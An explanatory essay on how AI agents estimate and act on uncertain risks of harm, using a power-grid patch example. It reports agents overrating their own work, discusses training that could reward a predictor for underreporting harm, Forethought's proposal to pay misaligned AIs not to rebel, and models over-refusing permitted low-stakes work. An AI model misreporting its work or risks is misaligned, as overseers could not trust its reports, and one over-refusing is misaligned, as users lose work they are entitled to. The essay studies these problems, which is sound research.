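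This distinction matters for a guardrail that decides whether to let an agent continue. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a program that used only fixed features of each task to predict whether software repairs would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.84, before the agent had done anything. A guardrail could similarly learn that patches to breakers are riskier than patches to printers, yet fail to detect when a particular patch is going wrong.

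### Whether agents foresee their own failures

Without special training, agents tend to overestimate their chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and asked each to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to predict which of 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis it could settle.

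| Model and task | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, software | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | 61% | 27% |
| Frontier model, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The model's conjecture forecasts were too high, and their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. But their AUROC was 0.71, so the model was fairly good at ranking the problems by difficulty.

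*AgentTime* (2026) compared models' own scores for their programming work with their results on hidden tests and found errors in both directions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. But on one task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both guessed about 70 per cent when their real scores were 7 and 14.5 per cent respectively.

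Models judge their answers to ordinary questions better than they judge their own work as agents. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105. Good calibration on such questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can judge its own work.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by telling the reviewer to look for bugs. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad work by about the same amount. Rescaling that model's original estimates to fit the known results reduced the error to 0.01. Rescaling estimates of a disaster this way would require a record of disasters.

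Better estimates may be enough to improve some decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could complete about half of them. Their choices were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After seeing their failures, several models accepted fewer contracts and made more money, though all of them remained overconfident.

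An agent's decisions do not always follow its estimates so closely. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence moved agents' stated probabilities by 3 points and their decisions by 48. An agent may therefore also need training in how to respond to uncertainty.

All these studies measured confidence in success, which is easy to check across many cases. They provide little evidence on whether a model can estimate the harm its work might cause. An agent that wrote the patch itself would need to estimate both success and harm, and overconfidence in its own code would make the patch look safer than it is.

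### Reporting how far explanations disagree

Even a well-calibrated number doesn't show how much the agent knows if it is reported alone. The original patch gets the same number as the patch with a long record, although models A, B and C disagree widely about the original. If the agent also reported the range of the models' estimates, it would be clear that asking the engineer was worthwhile.

*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) builds such a range by keeping every model whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the highest. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigned to the data. After 100 clean installations, model C's likelihood is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of model A's. With a threshold of 5 per cent, C stays in the set until there have been about 300 clean installations, which matches the rule of three. Giving C a low prior weight does not remove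 it any sooner.

Neural networks have too many possible settings to check one by one, so the method trains an ensemble, a group of networks that each fit the data well but differ from one another. Their predictions approximate the range. Disagreement about a new case suggests that the data are not enough to determine the answer. Training many copies of a large model takes a lot of computation. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, avoid retraining by combining relative likelihood with techniques from calibration. They produced credal sets for CLIP, which matches images with text, and TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. The sets did well in tests of how often they covered the right answer without being too wide, and of whether they could detect unfamiliar inputs.

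Another approach assigns probability to groups of outcomes without dividing it among the outcomes in each group. An agent could put 0.99 on "no blackout" and the remaining 0.01 on "blackout or no blackout", which gives a blackout a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.01. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes language models that do this for the next word or word fragment. It also describes research that asks models directly for lower and upper probabilities. These ranges need testing too, because a model can learn to state a range as easily as a number, and a range from 0 to 1 is never wrong but doesn't help the agent.

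Disagreement is useful only if the members of the ensemble make different mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any work began, all three made the same prediction on 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs in the finished work, the models agreed on 44 per cent of tasks and were right on 38 per cent of those. Models that learned from similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of safety. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the models must be wrong.

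### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Training can also reward a model for underreporting harm. If developers reward an agent for finishing installations, and its own harm estimate can stop an installation, the agent may earn more reward when its estimate is too low. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, and could check the actions of other AI systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues develop the part that makes predictions and give a mathematical argument for its safety, but they have not built the predictor.

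The predictor takes a statement, such as "this patch will cause a blackout", and returns a probability. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, given a broad prior over possible causal explanations and a fixed set of data. The training penalty is zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

Labels in the data separate direct observations from things people have said. "The utility's records list these controllers as type A" would count as something said. The predictor must give a separate probability to the claim that the controllers really are type A. This matters at the utility because model C is the possibility that the records are wrong. A second component, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts such as the controllers' true type, and the predictor can average over several sets of them before it answers.

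Developers must not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor according to what happens after people use its answers. They can include those events in the data for a later version, but only as facts to explain. The predictor can therefore learn that a low estimate would lead the utility to install the patch, but training does not reward it for that result.

A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. It compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system releases the answer, *p*₁, with the chance if it withholds the answer, *p*₀. The comparison uses log-odds:

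excess = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

The system withholds the answer if the excess is at least α, a margin the designer sets. If the chance of a blackout is 1 in 100,000 without the answer and 11 in 100,000 with it, the excess is about 2.4.

This rule limits the relative increase in the probability of harm, not the probability itself. At a margin of 2.3, it would block an answer that raised the probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million, but allow one that raised it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum for the probabilities, which can prevent the first result but not the second. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where silence is dangerous need a separate analysis.

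### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem concerns predictors that are still imperfect. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount over the whole period of use, compared with never answering. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training penalties, and prove that at any point in training

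P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short because it assumes that *C* exists and then averages over the bands. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small for harms that need many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail missed 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not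 assume independence. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it would favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

This argument is better suited to a predictor that systematically deceives people than to one that makes a single disastrous mistake, as could happen in the blackout example. There, one estimate that was too low could lead the utility to install the patch, without any coordination. The theorem would still hold, but *R* might be too large for the bound to be reassuring.

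A real system would have to meet several further conditions:

- The prior and the data must be neutral, so nobody can have chosen them to steer the predictor towards harm.
- The exact posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use, because small risks add up.
- For the related argument that the predictor will be accurate, the possible explanations must include a correct one.

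Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band during tests could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low, but finding none would not prove that the value is right.

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. They measure safety against the posterior rather than the true chance of harm. If the data contained no evidence of the hidden dependency in model C, the exact posterior could give it almost no weight, and a predictor that matched the posterior would approve the patch. The theorem would count that predictor as safe if the posterior put the extra risk of a blackout below the limit. The earlier guarantee for a guardrail that uses the most alarming credible theory compared the guardrail's estimate with the true chance of harm, but it required the true theory to be on the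 list.

The accuracy argument leaves a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues expect that, across the questions people usually ask, the predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not, given enough computing power. They acknowledge that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on unusual questions, and a question about an unprecedented disaster is likely to be unusual.

### Doubting the whole list

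Bengio and colleagues address the problem of a missing explanation by making the list enormous. It includes anything that can be expressed in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, so it would include model D, the tampered patch. But this doesn't help if the predictor gives D negligible weight or the Explainer never generates it. An ensemble has the same weakness. Its members may give different estimates for a controller unlike any in their training data, but they could all give confident estimates for a patch that an attacker has made to look routine.

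Training can reward a model for doubt only if some of the training cases call for it. Damani and colleagues created cases like this by removing the paragraphs that contained the answer. A developer could go further and collect past failures whose real cause was missing from the investigators' list of possible causes. The model would estimate the probability that each list was incomplete, and a proper scoring rule would reward accurate estimates. Incomplete lists are probably far more common than blackouts, so there could be enough cases for the model to learn from.

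Suppose the model learned that lists like the agent's omit the true explanation 2 per cent of the time. The agent could give "none of the above" a weight of 0.02 and reduce the weights on A, B and C in proportion. With nobody to ask, it should then install the patch only if the chance of disaster under the missing explanation is below about 1 in 220. The training would not provide an estimate of that chance. Past cases might help to estimate it if unforeseen causes tended to be about equally dangerous, but they would be a poor guide to the danger from an attacker who had studied the agent's checks.

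## Training a model to act cautiously when the odds are unknown

A model can estimate the chance of harm well and still act badly when that chance is uncertain, so developers may need to train that behavior too. Researchers have made language models more averse to gambles with known odds, but their methods do not target gambles with unknown odds. In simple tests, several models already avoid unknown odds more consistently than people do.

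### How people respond to unknown odds

People disagree about Ellsberg's urns. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) cites a survey of 39 experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of the participants were ambiguity-averse. The paper also describes a new experiment in which 18 of 27 participants made a choice that resembles Ellsberg's but that no standard theory of ambiguity aversion can explain. Some people who prefer the known urn may therefore have other reasons for doing so.

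*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, at changing prices. Only one account would pay out. The first had a one-third chance of being that account, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion, like the black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. People could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal payoffs in the two uncertain accounts.

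For each theory of choice, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much they would have to shrink a person's budgets for the choices to fit the theory. A score of 0.9 means a 10 per cent cut is enough.

| Theory | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with all three accounts equally likely | 28.6% |
| The better of alpha-maxmin and a looser single-probability theory | 50.0% |
| A broad class of theories that allow a range of probabilities | 68.2% |

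The looser theories fit more people partly because they rule out fewer choices. Alpha-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of an action's worst and best cases, fitted best when the weight on the worst case was just above one half. In this experiment, a weight of exactly one half means treating the uncertain accounts as equally likely, so people were only mildly ambiguity-averse on average. They also varied a lot, with alpha-maxmin better explaining the choices of 42.9 per cent of them and the single-probability theory those of 44.8 per cent. A developer who wanted a model to copy human caution would therefore still have to choose which people it should copy.

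### How language models choose between urns

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put Ellsberg's original two-urn questions to four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B), 100 times each. All 400 answers were ambiguity-averse. The models did not give the typical human answer to every question about preferences. On a question about loss aversion, for example, GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave the expected-utility answer every time.

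In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested four small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B). The models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. They varied the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Qwen3-8B was erratic. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which at first made it seem neutral.

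A general dislike of gambling does not explain these results. When the odds were known and Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it took a gamble about as soon as its expected value exceeded that of the guaranteed alternative. The same model strongly preferred the urn with known odds, so a language model can be ambiguity-averse with almost no risk aversion.

The test shows how consistent the preference is, but not how strong. Someone with no reason to expect more balls of one colour would value the two urns equally, so even a very slight preference could determine the choice every time. To measure its strength, a tester could raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switched. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) records how much people were willing to stake on such bets, and could be used to compare the model with humans.

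In Tak and colleagues' examples, only a red ball wins, so a model could choose the known urn only because it estimates that the other urn holds fewer red balls. Bini and colleagues ruled out this explanation by asking about both colours.

The preference was also easy to change. When Tak and colleagues added a pattern associated with sadness to the models' internal activity, Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B chose the known urn less often. Prompting Qwen3-4B to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often.

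### Why a textbook urn may mislead

Ellsberg's puzzle is famous, so a language model has probably read it many times along with the usual answer. It could repeat that answer without having a tendency that would affect how it manages a power grid. People disagree about the puzzle, so when four models give the same answer 400 times, recall seems at least as likely an explanation as a real disposition. Changing the prizes and the number of balls makes exact recall less likely, but the puzzle is still easy to recognise.

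Models' attitudes to known risks also depend on the situation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from their investment choices. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees, and they rejected options that were clearly worse than another. But their estimated preferences changed with the prompt. In the programming-contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that every model was risk-averse, but most became less so once their balance fell below −$2. An agent that takes more risks after losses could be dangerous in a long task that has started to go wrong.

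Tests based on realistic work may be more informative. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investing. In each task, the model receives information in stages, reports how dangerous the situation seems, and then decides what to do. This lets a tester separate the model's estimate of the danger from its response to that estimate.

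The scoring method also matters. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) used insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns to measure how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility. The method assumes the model has a single set of probabilities, so, as Helzner acknowledges, it cannot test for ambiguity aversion. A low score could come from careless choices or from a consistent preference for known odds.

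### Three dispositions that look alike

A developer who wants a cautious model could aim for risk aversion, ambiguity aversion, or a habit of asking and choosing reversible steps. The two patches from earlier illustrate the difference. Each has an 11 in 100,000 chance of causing a blackout, but only one has a long record to support that figure. An expected-value maximiser with nobody to ask values both at 0.45.

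A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to large losses even when it knows the odds. Constant absolute risk aversion is a simple version, in which the utility of a payoff *x* is

u(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*)

and a higher α means more aversion. With α at 0.001 in the patch's units, the agent would treat either patch as equivalent to a sure loss of about 15. It would refuse both, so the long record would make no difference.

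An ambiguity-averse agent would refuse the original patch and install the one with the long record. Under the smooth ambiguity rule with *a* = 0.1, the first is worth −8.1 and the second is still worth 0.45. The agent would also accept a much larger known risk if the saving were large enough.

An agent with a habit of asking would consult the engineer about the original patch and install the other one straight away. If it could restore the old software at one substation, it might also try the original patch there first. Asking already has the higher expected value in this example, but a trained habit might help a model that cannot reliably do the calculation. The habit does not help the agent decide when nobody is available to ask and no step can be undone.

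### Training a risk-averse character

The research organisation Forethought argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, mainly so that people can pay a system with bad goals not to rebel. In an example from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a system whose level of risk aversion, α, is 0.01 per dollar prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. A system that is too risk-averse, however, might steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

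Forethought argues that this disposition should be fairly easy to train. Under constant absolute risk aversion, adding the same amount to every outcome never changes the agent's choice, so trainers can reward the right choice without knowing what resources the agent already has or expects to get. Trainers also don't need to instill a precise degree of risk aversion, because many degrees would make such deals affordable. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from one pass over 32 examples.

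The main worry is that caution learned with small sums may not carry over to enormous stakes. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. In initial experiments, risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly, even to astronomical sums.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote twelve "constitutions", each with 8 to 13 first-person traits, and set the target level of risk aversion at α = 0.01 per dollar. At that level, a 50% chance of winning $100 is worth about $38 to the model. In one trait, which begins "I am risk-averse, not timid", the model accepts small risks that are clearly worthwhile.

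The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B. Each model wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or responding to an incident. Training moved the model's word choices towards those of a frozen copy of itself that had the constitution in its instructions. The training situations left out menus of two options with numerical odds, because the main test used menus with stated odds.

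In one test question, the model has $70,000 and can take either an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, it loses everything. The first option has an expected gain of $14,280 and the second $678,800. But under the target utility, losing everything is so much worse than missing a gain that the model should choose the first.

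On the main test, the Gemma students nearly matched their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format by hiding the decision inside a larger task, requiring an action through a software tool, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or removing the menu. The best students on the two Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on examples in the original format. Choosing the best of twelve students makes the new method look better, but probably not by enough to explain so large a gap. On the Gemma models, the ordinary training methods did as well as the new one or better.

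These results support the suspicion about textbook urns. A model can learn to answer cautiously in one format but lose much of that caution in another. The models trained on examples often bet their whole budget on the gamble when there was no menu.

On the Gemma models, the learned caution carried over strongly to decisions about computing time but more weakly to decisions about saving lives or about another person's money. The patch decision is more like the last two, because a blackout would mainly hurt the residents. An agent that was risk-averse only about its own resources might have no extra reason to protect the residents.

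Training also increased all four models' preference for immediate reward over later reward. This side effect could matter for safety if it made an agent less willing to wait for an inspection. General ability hardly changed, with scores on one broad knowledge test staying within 1.5 percentage points of their original values.

The test with words such as "likely" comes closest to measuring ambiguity, because the words set only loose bounds on the probabilities. But it does not compare the same gamble with known and unknown odds, and a model could translate each word into a number. The target utility takes a single set of probabilities as given, so it provides no reason to treat the two patches differently.

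### Training against the worst answers

Developers often improve language models by having people compare answers, training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then training the language model to get high scores from the reward model. This training usually maximises the average score, so many good answers can outweigh a rare disastrous one.

Earlier researchers trained models using conditional value-at-risk, the average score of a chosen share of the worst answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, made this share adjustable. During training, they repeatedly picked a share from a range, generated several answers with that setting, and rewarded the model for improving the lowest-scoring part. A user can then choose the setting without retraining the model.

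Liu and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for individual settings. Building the setting into some of the model's parameters gave more reliable control than stating it in the prompt. They also proved that unseen settings within the training range can add only a limited error, which shrinks as the training settings get closer together.

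The uncertainty here comes from variation in the model's own answers, and the method treats the reward model's scores as correct. If the reward model scores a dangerous answer too highly, training will not treat that answer as one of the worst. The method therefore protects against a known kind of risk but does not address ambiguity about how harmful an answer is. A developer could come closer to addressing that ambiguity by scoring each answer with several reward models that disagree and training on the lowest score.

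Very rare failures would still be hard to train against, because most batches of sampled answers would not contain one. Training on a smaller share of each batch would not change that.

### Written guidance for unclear cases

Developers also write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three goals: deploying models gradually in ways that help developers and users, preventing serious harm, and maintaining OpenAI's licence to operate. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the document explains how to balance them in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Anthropic, too, trains its Claude models partly on written principles.

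A general value such as harm minimisation does not determine what an agent should do when the chance of harm is unclear. The agent could minimise the average chance of harm or the highest plausible chance. If it had to choose between the patch with the long record and a change whose chance of disaster was somewhere between zero and 20 in 100,000, centred on 10, it would choose the change if it were minimising the average chance and the patch if it were minimising the highest.

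A developer could give the agent more specific guidance to take greater care when its estimate of a serious harm depends on little or conflicting evidence. The developer could also explain when to ask, and how much the agent should give up to keep a decision reversible. This guidance may work better if it describes traits. Dhoot and colleagues found that on all four models, traits that described what the model was like ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. These findings may not carry over from risk aversion to doubt, but a developer could test them the same way.

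### A test that isolates ambiguity

A better test would keep the average chance of harm the same and change only how well established that chance is. The two patches are such a pair. At first, the tester would leave out the engineer, because even an expected-value maximiser treats the patches differently when it can ask the engineer. The tester would then vary how much each patch saves to find the smallest saving at which the model installs it.

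| Type of agent | Smallest saving, patch with a long record | Smallest saving, original patch |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Risk-averse (α = 0.001) | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Ambiguity-averse (smooth rule, *a* = 0.1) | 0.55 | 9.1 |
| Maxmin, with a weight on model C of 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.55 |

If a model requires a large saving before it will choose either patch, it is risk-averse or treats a blackout as worse than the test assumes. If it requires a larger saving for the original patch than for the other, it may be ambiguity-averse, or it may have miscalculated the average, perhaps by concentrating on model C. The tester could ask for its estimate before the decision, though models do not always act on the probabilities they state.

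A second comparison, based on the earlier example of two suppliers whose failure rates are known only on average, avoids this problem. The tester separately offers the model three installations, one on a controller drawn at random from both suppliers, one on a controller from the first supplier, and one on a controller from the second. If the model estimates that the first supplier's failure rate is above average, it must estimate that the second's is below average. A model that accepts the random controller but refuses both of the others is therefore avoiding unknown odds, because neither risk aversion nor any single estimate of the failure rates can explain that pattern. Ellsberg used the same logic when he asked about both red and black.

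The tester should also tell the model what range of probabilities the evidence allows. Otherwise, it can be impossible to tell how much the model dislikes ambiguity from how much ambiguity it sees. Dembo and colleagues show that the same choices can fit two different people. One considers every possible probability for the uncertain accounts and puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case. The other follows maxmin but considers only probabilities between one sixth and one half.

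The tester should present the evidence as logs and inspection reports during ordinary work, without urns or any mention of ambiguity, so that the model relies less on recall. The model should act through its usual software tools, since its answer to a direct question may not match what it would do. The tester would repeat each case with different industries, numbers and orders of events.

Finally, the tester would let the model consult the engineer again, for a fee of 0.1. A model with a useful habit of asking would ask about the original patch but not about the one with the long record. If it asked about both, it would probably be responding to the word "blackout" rather than to what the engineer could tell it.

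### Training on doubt directly

Cases like these could also provide training data. Suppose a simulator picks model A, B or C for each patch without telling the agent which, and rewards the agent with the expected value of its choice under that model. Installing a patch under model C would then score −49 every time, so the agent could learn about the risk without waiting for a rare simulated blackout. If C applied in 1 per cent of the cases, ordinary training would teach the agent to behave like a Bayesian that gives C a weight of 0.01.

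To teach the agent to be cautious about the weight itself, the developer could divide the cases into groups in which C applied 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent of the time. The developer would not tell the agent which group a case came from, and would base its reward on its average score in the group where it did worst. Always installing the patch averages −1.55 in the last group, while asking averages at least 0.80 in every group, so the agent should learn to ask. If no engineer was available, it should learn to abstain.

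This would train a maxmin agent with a limited range of weights, and the developer would still have to justify the range. The agent might also learn only how to handle simulated patches, so the developer should test it on a different kind of work.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model can pass almost any test of caution by refusing everything. Over-refusal is the main drawback of training for caution, and tests that contain only dangerous cases do not detect it.

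Suppose agents handle 10,000 separate patches like the original one, and the weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 match how often each model is right.

| Policy | Total expected value | Expected number of blackouts |
|---|---|---|
| Install every patch | 4,500 | 1.1 |
| Ask about every patch | 8,400 | 0.1 |
| Refuse every patch | 0 | 0 |

Asking prevents about 90 per cent of the expected blackouts and keeps most of the savings. Refusing everything prevents the remaining 0.1 expected blackouts but gives up a value of 8,400, calculated after subtracting 5,000 for each blackout. If the old software is also dangerous, refusing will not prevent every blackout.

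A model that asks about trivial changes could make its important questions less useful, because an engineer who receives thousands of questions may start to approve changes without looking. The fee of 0.1 does not account for this, since it is based on the assumption that the engineer inspects each set of controllers properly.

Dhoot and colleagues checked for excessive caution in two ways. One set of questions used options like Forethought's $10 theft, which offer a high probability of a small gain and appeal to a model that is too risk-averse. The other used gambles that the target agent would be nearly indifferent to taking. The character-trained Gemma-4-31B answered the second set without calculating and was over-cautious on every question, even though its constitution described the exact degree of risk aversion it was meant to have.

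A test of ambiguity aversion needs similar checks. Each patch with wide uncertainty about the odds and a possible loss of 5,000 could be paired with one that has the same uncertainty but a possible loss of 5. The agent should install the second patch without asking, because doing so is worthwhile under any of the three models. The tester would report how often the agent refused or asked about these low-stakes patches and how often it installed the dangerous ones. Training could use the same pairs and penalize each kind of mistake in proportion to the loss it causes.

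An adjustable setting like Liu and colleagues' could also reduce over-refusal, because a model can be less careful when writing a story than when giving medical advice. The developer would still need to limit how far users could turn down the caution when other people would suffer the harm. The developer would also need to check that, at that limit, the model does not refuse so often that people stop using it.
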